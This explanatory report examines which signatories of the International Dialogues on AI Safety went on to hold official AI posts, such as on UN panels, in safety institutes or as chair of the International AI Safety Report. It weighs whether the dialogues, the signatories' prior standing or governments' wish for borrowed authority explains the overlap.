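# From unofficial AI safety dialogues to official posts: who moved, how they were chosen and what it changed

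## What are the unofficial dialogues, and what counts as an official role?

An unofficial dialogue is a meeting of people from different countries who discuss state policy without speaking for their governments. Diplomats call this Track II. Since 2023, several such meetings have taken up AI safety, which means keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The best documented are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series where Chinese and Western scientists agree on and sign a statement. Some signatories have also held posts that governments created. These include seats on United Nations bodies on AI, places in national AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that study and test advanced AI), and the chair of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that governments agreed on at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November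 2023.

The clear overlap between people who attended the dialogues and people who held official roles is hard to interpret. The scientists may have taken ideas from the meetings into government, or governments may have wanted them anyway, for the same reasons the organizers invited them.

### Unofficial, official and mixed meetings

Track II describes the capacity in which people speak, so it does not exclude people with government ties. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, allows links such as close professional contacts, as long as everyone understands that participants speak for themselves. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues) uses the looser term "informal diplomacy" for any flexible channel that includes non-state actors and aims to build trust.

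The distinction between unofficial and official roles is less clear in China. Guest and colleagues expected participants from Chinese institutions to have, on average, closer government connections than Americans, because the Chinese state has more influence over universities and companies. Their example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops advanced models and is funded by the central and municipal governments. Its founding chairman, Zhang HongJiang, signed the first three IDAIS statements. There was a similar imbalance at the Pugwash conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons, where Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. So Chinese officials may have listened to a scientist well before offering them a formal post.

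Official talks differ in that governments set them up and send representatives. One example is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the General Assembly established it by resolution 79/325 to bring together governments and other interested parties.

Mixed meetings fall between the two. Officials attend them in a personal capacity, or an office-holder hosts them for scholars. Diplomats sometimes call these Track 1.5. In May 2026 Singapore organised a scientific exchange on AI safety, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists academics, a Huawei researcher and a member of Japan's AI Safety Institute among the participants. A month earlier Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public meeting on Capitol Hill where two IDAIS signatories spoke, Xue Lan of Tsinghua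 University and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The speakers had no mandate from their governments.

IDAIS is closer to this middle ground than the word "scientists" suggests. Its signatories include Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of Singapore's state agency for information and media; Karine Perset, who heads AI work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD); and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under China's industry ministry. IDAIS is still unofficial in that its statements bind no government.

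### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four people convened the first meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, organised the meeting with Russell's centre and the Ditchley Foundation. In *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR.AI's staff wrote that the meeting aimed to build a shared understanding of the risks, prepare for further cooperation and inform intergovernmental processes, so influencing policy was part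 of the plan from the beginning.

| Meeting | Date | Venue | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Ditchley Park | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | Safe AI Forum |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
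| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

The London meeting was the fifth in the series, and all four conveners attended. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (Tsinghua University, 2026) lists the whole series, and *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, 2026) gives the London meeting's dates and venue. The UN General Assembly appointed its 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI two months before the meeting, so no one can have been appointed to the panel for attending it.

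The timing of the Oxford meeting is less clear. The organisers' event page puts it on 31 October 2023, but FAR.AI's announcement of the finished meeting is dated 30 October. The exact date matters because the UN Secretary-General convened his 39-member High-Level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences both belonged to that body and signed the Oxford statement. Because the two events were so close together, and invitations to both presumably went out some time before, the order of the dates is poor evidence that either led to the other.

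Participants typically spend a day or more in discussion, draft a statement, and then take it to people with power. In Beijing they met senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second day. In Venice they were joined by policymakers and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. In Shanghai they again met senior officials and technology executives. That dialogue took place on the sidelines of the World AI Conference, China's main annual gathering on AI, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter's recap of the conference. Through these meetings, proposals can reach government without any participant being appointed to a post. If a proposal from one of the statements later appears in official policy, it may have been brought there by a participant in office or by an official who heard it at a dialogue.

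The Safe AI Forum has run the series for most of the series' existence. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the forum after helping to develop the Oxford meeting, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. It began under FAR.AI's fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity lends a new project its legal and financial status. FAR.AI announced the completed separation in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), and its chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the forum's board in a personal capacity. The forum's known funding comes from American philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 for its work on AI policy, and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues themselves. The forum says it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

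Hosts and guests overlap a good deal. Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Robert Trager, who signed the statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, directs the Oxford initiative that co-hosted the London meeting, and the president of the Berggruen Institute signed in Venice. Most conferences come about this way, and none of this is improper. But the people in these networks already ran institutions, so it is harder to credit the dialogues with participants' later careers.

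### What the public record leaves out

The home page of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists signatories by meeting, with 19 names for Oxford, 24 for Beijing, 31 for Venice and 32 for Shanghai. For IDAIS, "participant" normally means someone on these lists.

The lists have gaps. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, appears among the prominent attendees at Shanghai but not among the signatories. Ya-Qin Zhang is missing from the Venice list, although according to the organisers' own account he attended, and a photograph in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* shows him at the venue with the other three conveners. The job titles are more misleading. Under the statement of October 2023, the website describes Bengio as chair of the international scientific report,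 a post that did not exist until after the Bletchley summit in November. The website evidently doesn't match titles to the date of signing, so a reader could wrongly conclude that Bengio already held the post at the first dialogue. Other evidence is needed to establish who held which post at the time.

Unofficial talks between the two countries on AI also began before IDAIS. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy started a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and John Allen, then president of Brookings, wrote about it together in 2020. Fu later signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. For someone like her, October 2023 is too late a cutoff for "before the dialogues".

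Smaller meetings have grown up around the series. On 3 March 2026 the Safe AI Forum and Peking University's Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding held a workshop for more than twenty Chinese and American experts. The institute's *Exchange Event with the Scholar Delegation from the U.S. Safe AI Forum* (2026) lists the experts' universities. Three days later the forum's staff visited Tsinghua University, where these unofficial visitors met Tsinghua scholars and experts from two bodies close to the state, CAICT and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to an AI safety institute. *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026), by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, names the Tsinghua scholars but identifies the experts from CAICT and CnAISDA only by organisation.

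This reticence is deliberate. Guest and colleagues advised organisers never to reveal who said what, and to consider keeping the guest list confidential too, since some people find it easier to come and speak freely if nobody knows they are there. They conceded that this secrecy reduces credibility, and suggested announcing only some of the names as a compromise. Heide wrote this advice with two colleagues in the same month as the first IDAIS meeting, which he had helped to develop, so it is a fair guide to how people in this field think. Any count of participants in office is therefore a minimum. The missing names are probably not a random sample, because people with sensitive government ties have the most reason to stay off a list.

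### Ranking the official roles

An official role is a post that a government or an intergovernmental body created or filled, anything from a paid executive job to an unpaid advisory position. These posts differ enormously in power, and the list below runs roughly from most powerful to least.

1. Running an institute. The head of an AI safety institute directs staff, spends a budget and has a large say in what the institute studies or tests. Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed in Beijing and Venice, is executive director of Singapore's.
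2. Chairing a report. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, and the independent experts who wrote the 2026 edition had full discretion over its content, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A chair can shape what governments read about the evidence, though not what they do about it.
3. Sitting on an advisory body. A member of the High-Level Advisory Body had one voice among 39, and a member of the UN Scientific Panel has one among 40.
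4. Advising a report. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to the expert advisory panel of the 2026 report. These people bring a government's confidence with them, but the final text was not theirs to decide.
5. Contributing text. More than 100 experts contributed to the same report, and most of them can have shaped only a small part of it.

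The order reflects the formal power of each post, which is not the same as influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank whose president signed the Venice statement, describes Xue Lan as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Such advice may have more influence than a seat on a large international panel.

Some posts do not count as official roles. Sebastian Hallensleben, a Venice signatory, chairs the committee that drafts European technical standards on AI, but the standards organisations behind it are not government bodies. Former offices, such as Robinson's presidency or Fu's time as vice minister, are part of a person's prior standing, meaning the reputation, posts and government contacts that person had before joining a dialogue. Officials like Perset and Ong do hold official roles, but they seem to have come to the dialogues because of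 those roles, so it would be a mistake to count them as scientists who entered government because of a dialogue.

### Three explanations for the overlap

The *transmission* explanation is that scientists come to agree on certain risks and remedies at the dialogues, then press for policies that reflect those ideas once they hold official posts. Guest and colleagues hoped for something like this. They pointed to international networks of experts that seem to have helped nuclear arms control, and they wanted dialogues to raise concern about AI safety and help lead to cooperation between states. Dialogues could do both without any participant taking office. Ya-Qin Zhang, a convener of IDAIS, has gone further and said that many governments, including China's, have used its statements as a reference in forming policy. His remark, which the organisers published in *Scientists Call for Global AI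 Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, is about the statements, not the appointments.

If transmission is right, appointments should tend to come after a person's first dialogue, with some sign that whoever made the appointment had noticed the dialogue. Proposals distinctive to the dialogue statements should appear in official work after participants arrive, and participants should push for them harder than colleagues on the same body who never attended. The strongest evidence would be a junior participant with little reputation who gained a post soon after a meeting. The signatory lists include some junior people, such as a doctoral student at ETH Zurich who signed in Oxford, Venice and Shanghai.

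The *prior-standing* explanation holds that dialogues and governments picked from the same small pool of well-known people. It predicts that appointees had prizes, offices and government contacts before they attended, that equally eminent scientists who did not attend received posts about as often, and that appointees' views in office match what they were already writing. The Carnegie Endowment's history of CnAISDA partly supports both explanations. It credits years of positioning by well-placed figures such as Fu, Yao and Xue, who took part in both international discussions of AI risk and domestic policymaking, which had its own priorities. It also traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, years before the first IDAIS meeting.

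A third possibility is *borrowed authority*, in which governments appoint eminent scientists so that a new body will look serious. This explanation is about motive, and it and prior standing can both be true. If it is right, famous scientists should mostly hold visible posts with little decision-making power, official announcements should emphasize their prizes, and governments should feel free to ignore their recommendations. The explanation looks much weaker if governments give prominent scientists budgets and staff, or change policy on their advice.

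Attendance could also count against a candidate. Guest and colleagues warned that outsiders might see Chinese and American participants as improperly engaging with adversaries, which could damage their careers or credibility. The dialogues might therefore have helped some participants into office and kept others out. A list of appointees would show only the first group, so the comparison should give equal weight to participants whom no government appointed and eminent scientists who never attended.

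## How many dialogue participants hold official roles?

Fifty-eight people signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements. Three of them, Yoshua Bengio, Zeng Yi and Kwok-Yan Lam, came from universities or research institutes and have held an AI post that a government or the United Nations created. Four others already worked for a government body or the OECD when they signed. The total is therefore three, or seven if serving officials count, and it can reach 17 under a loose enough definition of an official role.

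### Building the list

FAR.AI hosts a page for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) that lists 47 people and tags the statements each signed. Nobody seems to have properly updated the tags after the July 2025 Shanghai meeting, since only Fu Ying has a Shanghai tag. The fuller lists from IDAIS have 32 names for Shanghai, 11 of which are not among the 47, bringing the total to 58 people.

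The newcomers include Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs an AI programme at Cambridge; and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun. Concordia AI, whose chief executive Brian Tse signed in Shanghai, confirms several of the names, including Hendrycks and Zhu, in *Special Edition*.

Five Chinese signatories appear with the family name first on some lists and last on others, so anyone repeating the count with a simple text comparison would count them twice. FAR.AI's page lists Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum as signing in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, but the statement lists show him only in Venice. This difference doesn't affect the total.

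Thirty of the 58 signed only one statement. Six signed all four: Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, and two organisers, Fynn Heide and Adam Gleave. "Participant" therefore includes both people who have shaped the series from the start and people who came once.

The total of 58 covers only the statements of 2023 to 2025. The London meeting of April 2026 adds nobody to it, because the text of Tsinghua University's account names only the four conveners as signatories. Some of the other London signatories may well be new to the series.

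### Who holds a post

The table covers AI posts in national and international bodies. It leaves out people who only contributed to a report or gave informal advice.

| Name | First statement signed | Official role | Date | Rank of role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok-Yan Lam | Beijing, March 2024 | Executive director, Singapore AI Safety Institute | In post by 2025 | Runs an institute |
| Yoshua Bengio | Oxford, October 2023 | Chair, International AI Safety Report | After the November 2023 summit | Chairs a report |
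| Yoshua Bengio | | Member, now co-chair, UN Scientific Panel | Appointed February 2026 | Sits on (and co-chairs) an advisory body |
| Zeng Yi | Oxford, October 2023 | Member, High-Level Advisory Body | 26 October 2023 | Sits on an advisory body |
| Zeng Yi | | China's nominee, expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report | On the list of July 2025 | Advises a report |
| Karine Perset | Oxford, October 2023 | Acting head of the OECD's division for AI and emerging digital technologies | In post when she signed | Serving official |
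| Ong Chen Hui | Venice, September 2024 | Assistant chief executive, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | In post when she signed | Serving official |
| Wei Kai | Shanghai, July 2025 | Director of the AI institute at CAICT | In post when he signed | Serving official |
| Hu Naying | Shanghai, July 2025 | Senior business executive, AI institute at CAICT | In post when she signed | Serving official |

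Of the three outsiders, Bengio has the most prominent posts, Zeng has the most ordinary ones, and only Lam runs an organisation with an official mandate. The UN's later roster, *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, lists Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state, and James Manyika of Google as co-chairs, and Zeng as one of the other 37 members.

The Oxford statement, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI published it in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, is a better guide to job titles in October 2023 than the dialogue website. Bengio's entry in that version does not mention an international report. The website also seems to be wrong about Perset, listing her as a professor of electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This looks like a copying error, since the entry just above hers,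 for Dylan Hadfield-Menell, has the same line, and he does teach there.

The serving officials hold different kinds of posts. According to *Special Edition*, CAICT evaluates AI systems for safety, advises on policy and helps to set standards. The head of its AI institute may well have more day-to-day influence on policy than a member of a large UN panel. Hu's authority is much harder to judge from her title. Counting her as an office-holder is generous, but leaving her out would mean treating two employees of the same state institute differently.

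### How many seats the signatories fill

Few members of the two UN bodies have signed an IDAIS statement. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists 39 people, of whom only Zeng has signed one (2.6 per cent). The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the 40 members of the UN Scientific Panel, of whom only Bengio has signed one (2.5 per cent). No one has sat on both bodies, so two of their 79 members have signed.

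The result is almost the same for the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. Zeng is the only signatory among the 31 members named in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025, when Australia and the Philippines had yet to nominate someone. He is also the only one among the 32 panel members in the author list of the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues.

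These percentages understate how well the signatories did, because UN bodies spread their seats across the world, while most signatories work in China, the United States, Britain or Canada. People whom the UN lists under those four countries held six of the 39 seats on the High-Level Advisory Body, and they hold six of the 40 on the Scientific Panel. Those are the seats that most signatories could realistically have filled, and signatories took one of the six on each body. Because each figure is a single person, one different choice would have made it zero or doubled it.

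China's seats show how much the result depends on individuals. The High-Level Advisory Body and the Scientific Panel have each had two Chinese members. Zeng served on the first with Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. The two on the Scientific Panel are Song Haitao, an AI expert, and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud computing business. Zhang, Song and Wang signed none of the four statements. For the safety report's advisory panel, China nominated a scientist, while the other three countries chose people in government service. Canada and Britain sent scientific advisers, and the United States sent a lawyer from the Department of Commerce.

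Singapore and the OECD are more telling cases. Both had a signatory on their own staff when the July 2025 list came out, and both nominated someone else to the advisory panel. Singapore chose Denise Wong, who had the same rank as Ong at the same agency. The OECD chose Audrey Plonk, a deputy director, rather than Perset. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as the division of work inside each organisation, but having signed a statement was evidently not a decisive qualification.

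It is also not unusual for one person to hold several of these posts, which makes Zeng and Bengio look less exceptional. Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer, sat on the High-Level Advisory Body and is Japan's nominee to the report's advisory panel. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras is India's nominee to the same panel and also sits on the UN Scientific Panel. Neither signed an IDAIS statement.

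The overlap is greatest among contributors to the safety report. The author list of the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues includes his three fellow conveners, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, who shares the Turing Award with Bengio, and Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton. With Bengio and Zeng, at least seven signatories worked on the report. This is to be expected, since Bengio led it and a chair would naturally turn to people he knew and respected.

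### From government into the dialogues

More people have come to the dialogues from government than have gone the other way. At least four signatories had held high public office before they first signed:

- Fu Ying had been a Chinese vice minister.
- Mary Robinson had been UN High Commissioner for Human Rights as well as president of Ireland.
- Sana Khareghani had run the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. By the time the first dialogue took place she had moved to King's College London, and she also leads policy work at Responsible AI UK, a research programme.
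- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, known as Tino, had been a justice of the Supreme Court of California. He signed in Venice as president of the Carnegie Endowment.

Including the four serving officials, eight people brought experience of government to the dialogues, compared with three outsiders with official AI posts. The comparison is a little unfair, since a career in government can last decades and the dialogues are only three years old. But organisers had links to government without having to wait for a participant to be appointed. Khareghani's old job was the most relevant, because she had managed AI policy for the UK, which hosted the Bletchley summit just after the first dialogue.

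Felten is harder to classify. His entry on the dialogue website lists only his posts at Princeton, but he had been a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House, and when he signed in Oxford he sat on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. That board deals with surveillance and counter-terrorism, so he does not belong in a table of AI posts.

In September 2024, the month of the Venice meeting, Governor Gavin Newsom of California enlisted Cuéllar and two other scholars to advise the state on safeguards for advanced AI. This is an official role, but the counts here leave it out because they cover only national and international bodies. Including state governments would add one to the number of appointees.

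Almost none of these people became regulars. Fu signed three statements, but Robinson, Khareghani, Cuéllar, Felten and all four serving officials signed only one each. Robinson joined the Venice meeting on its second day, after the discussions the statement was based on. For her, and perhaps for others in the group, the dialogue was probably more like a briefing followed by a signature than a long collaboration. By contrast, Bengio signed four statements, Zeng three and Lam two.

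### Prominent signatories without a post

Most of the best-known signatories are not on the membership lists of the two UN bodies or the report's advisory panel. None of the three lists includes Hinton, Yao, Russell, Max Tegmark, Hendrycks, Robert Trager or Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on existential risk. Some of these people surely advise governments without being on a public list.

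Hadfield is perhaps the most interesting case of someone without a seat on any of the three bodies. She signed all four statements and holds a Johns Hopkins chair in AI alignment and governance, the subjects these bodies discuss. Her absence suggests that regular attendance is not enough to win a seat. Of the four people who signed every statement and were not on the organisers' staff, only Bengio sits on any of the bodies.

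Hinton holds no official role, but he has met senior officials. Around the time of the Shanghai dialogue, he and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's Communist Party secretary and a member of the 24-member Politburo. Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. *Special Edition* describes both meetings and notes that the official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed. Most members of a 40-person panel will never get to meet officials this senior, so Hinton's absence from the lists does not mean that governments ignore him.

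Several signatories work in industry, including Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, Li Hang of ByteDance, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. A company job did not rule them out of the High-Level Advisory Body, which included senior people from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony.

Among the junior participants, neither Chen Xin, the Zurich doctoral student, nor He Tianxing, an assistant professor at Tsinghua who signed twice, is on any of the lists. The three outsiders who hold posts all had senior research jobs.

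### How the total changes with the definition

The result depends partly on whom we count as a participant. Five signatories worked for the organisations that ran the meetings: Heide, McGurk, Isabella Duan and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, and Gleave of FAR.AI. They attended as part of their jobs, so there is a good case for leaving them out. One could also leave out the four conveners, because people who started the series can hardly owe their standing to being invited to it.

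The number also depends on what counts as an official role. A broad count would include the five contributors to the 2026 safety report; Xue Lan, for advising China's State Council; and Sebastian Hallensleben, whom the International Dialogues on AI Safety describe as a member of an unnamed EU expert advisory board. An even broader count would add Zhang HongJiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan, who have each led the state-funded Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

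| What counts as an official role | All 58 signatories | 53 without staff | 49 without staff or conveners |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI posts held by outsiders | 3 (5%) | 3 (6%) | 2 (4%) |
| The same, plus serving officials | 7 (12%) | 7 (13%) | 6 (12%) |
| The same, plus report contributors and other advisers | 14 (24%) | 14 (26%) | 10 (20%) |
| The same, plus heads of the Beijing Academy | 17 (29%) | 17 (32%) | 13 (27%) |

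Excluding the staff makes little difference, but excluding the conveners matters more than the percentages show. It removes Bengio, who holds the two most visible posts, and leaves Zeng and Lam as the only outsiders with official roles.

The definition of a role makes far more difference, with the share rising almost sixfold from the top row to the bottom. Most of that rise comes from people with little formal power or with jobs that may not be official. Saying that nearly a third of participants hold official roles is defensible, but it treats a contributor to one report the same as the head of a national institute. The top row is the most useful for judging whether the dialogues lead to office.

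The bottom row is the least certain because it depends on how one classifies Chinese institutions. If heading a publicly funded laboratory counts as an official role, then a professorship at a state university arguably does too, and nearly every Chinese signatory outside the private companies would qualify. Applied to Western universities, the same rule would include Russell, Dawn Song and anyone else on a public payroll, making the category too broad to be very informative.

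## How did Yoshua Bengio come to lead the International AI Safety Report?

The British government chose Yoshua Bengio to lead the report and announced its choice on 2 November 2023, two or three days after the first IDAIS meeting. The timing is weak evidence that the meeting led to his appointment, because by then he had spent eight weeks on the advisory board of the UK's own AI taskforce, and he also sat on a scientific board at the United Nations. The dialogues are more likely to have influenced his choice of advisers once he was in charge.

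### From the Turing Award to Bletchley Park

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind almost all of today's AI. He became widely known as a campaigner on AI risk only in 2023. That March he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Max Tegmark co-founded. In May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July he and Stuart Russell testified about AI's risks at the same US Senate subcommittee hearing. They were two of the four people who convened IDAIS, which first met three months later.

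Official bodies appointed him as an adviser that same summer. In August the UN Secretary-General named him to a new Scientific Advisory Board, which covers science in general and is separate from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. On 7 September the British government appointed him to the external advisory board of its Frontier AI Taskforce, which had started in April with £100 million to research AI safety and advise ministers.

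Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* lists seven appointees. Only Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had led a language model alignment team at OpenAI, were AI researchers. The others included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was one of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's two representatives for the coming summit. So Clifford, one of the summit's main organisers, sat on the board with Bengio well before the government announced who would chair the report.

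The taskforce had also hired researchers with experience at Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI and at the Center for AI Safety. British officials therefore had their own contacts in this network before the meeting at Ditchley Park. The taskforce soon became the UK AI Safety Institute, which later hosted the secretariat for Bengio's report. His seat on the taskforce's board was probably the most useful of his earlier posts, because it put him in contact with the people who would run the project.

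### What officials said about the choice

The UK, as host of the Bletchley summit, commissioned Bengio to chair the report. The UK government's *Statement by the Chair on 2 November 2023* (2023) gave only two grounds for choosing him, his Turing Award and his membership of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. When the government updated its notice on the report in July 2025, it cited the same two credentials. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, an announcement from the Quebec AI institute he founded, used much of the same wording but mentioned his academic posts instead of the UN board.

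Clifford was more candid before a committee of MPs on 8 November, when he called it "an achievement for the UK to persuade Yoshua Bengio", whom he described as arguably the godfather of AI (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The word "persuade" suggests that the government sought out Bengio and not the other way round. Bengio also seems to have had conditions. In his foreword to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024), he wrote that it had been important to him that the government agreed to give the scientists complete independence.

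All of this fits the prior-standing explanation well, because a scientist who can set terms doesn't need a dialogue to get noticed. It also fits the borrowed-authority explanation, since the official statement mentioned his prize first.

Clifford also told MPs that the report would be the first "track 2 process across countries on this". He expected governments to nominate experts from outside government, "largely academics", so that all 28 countries could take part as equals. This stretches the usual meaning of Track II, because governments commissioned the report and nominated its panel. Its chair therefore held an official role, even if everyone involved spoke only for themselves. But Clifford clearly saw unofficial scientific exchange as a model to copy.

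He also said that he had done "some track 2 work" himself over the summer, alongside a lot of work with the Chinese government. He did not name the meetings, but they cannot have included the first IDAIS meeting, which came later, although some of the same people may have been involved. The British government was evidently using unofficial channels before IDAIS first met.

### Did IDAIS play any part?

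Neither the government's statement nor Clifford's explanation of the choice mentions IDAIS. This is only weak evidence that IDAIS had no influence, because governments usually cite prizes and positions when they announce an appointment and leave out informal conversations.

The best argument that Bengio's dialogue with Chinese scientists influenced his appointment is that the UK needed a chair China would accept. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the summit split into two tracks on its second day. Sunak chaired a session on security testing for like-minded countries, which did not include China. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired a session for ministers from all the countries, and its main product was the agreement on the scientific report. The report was therefore one of the few things at Bletchley that China fully joined. Bengio had just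 convened a meeting with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of the best-connected AI scientists in China, which would have counted in his favour.

The people involved may not have reasoned this way, though, and the dates make it unlikely that they did. The Oxford meeting ended at most three days before the announcement, and it would be odd to choose the leader of an international report that quickly. Officials did not say when they first approached Bengio. If IDAIS helped at all, it was probably because planning the meeting showed British officials that he could work with Chinese colleagues. His Turing Award, his warnings and his seat on the taskforce's board explain the choice well enough without IDAIS.

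### Who chose the other contributors

Bengio's appointment was one of many. The interim report of May 2024 had 75 contributors, and the full report of January 2025 had 96. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes the two main routes by which they joined.

The chair appoints the writers and the senior advisers, established researchers who guide the writers and comment on drafts. He also has the final decision on the report's scope and wording. The secretariat handles recruitment and advises him on the choice of writers, but he can overrule it. Governments and international bodies nominate the Expert Advisory Panel. The secretariat leads the panel's formation, working with the countries concerned, which gives British officials some informal influence over a group they do not select.

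Seven people connected with the dialogues or with Chinese work on AI safety show how the two routes differ. The table compares the interim report, the full report that the UK government published in January 2025, and the edition by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

| Name | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 | Who had the power to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Bengio |
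| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Bengio |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Bengio |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Not listed | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Bengio |
| Dawn Song | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Not listed | Bengio |
| Kwan Yee Ng | Writer | Writer | Writer | Bengio |
| Zeng Yi | Panel member | Panel member | Panel member | Chinese government |

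The last column is slightly less certain for 2026, because the published selection rules formally cover only the two versions of the first report. Bengio most likely kept the same powers, since the government still pointed readers to those rules in July 2025, when work on the second report was under way. Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had left by October 2025, since *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025) does not list her among the senior advisers.

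Signatories were far better represented among the senior advisers, whom a fellow signatory chose, than on the panel, which governments filled. In January 2025 at least six of the 32 advisers (19 per cent) were people who have signed an IDAIS statement: the five in the table and Ed Felten of Princeton. On the panel, one of the 33 members (3 per cent) was a signatory.

Some of that gap arose because IDAIS mostly attracts professors. Clifford had expected academics on the panel, but about half of the nominees in January 2025 worked for a ministry, a government agency or an international organisation, and IDAIS signatories were unlikely to fill those seats. Even among the other half, Zeng was the only signatory.

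### The Chinese advisers

Yao and Zhang are the cases where the dialogues most plausibly made a difference. They are the only senior advisers from universities in mainland China in all three editions, and they convened the first IDAIS meeting with Bengio a few months before the interim report. The timing is consistent with the dialogue leading to their appointments, and the person who appointed them certainly knew about the dialogue.

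Still, Bengio could plausibly have chosen two such eminent people without the dialogue. If he had picked a little-known Chinese researcher whom he first met at Ditchley Park, that choice would be much harder to explain without it. A senior adviser's role is also modest. Yao and Zhang could comment on drafts and suggest changes, but the writers decided what to accept, and Bengio had the last word.

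Ng came from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and is the only person from a mainland Chinese organisation in the writing group of any edition. Writers draft the text and senior advisers only review it, so Ng may have influenced the report's content more than some of its famous contributors. On the public record, Ng's official work as a writer began more than a year before Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025.

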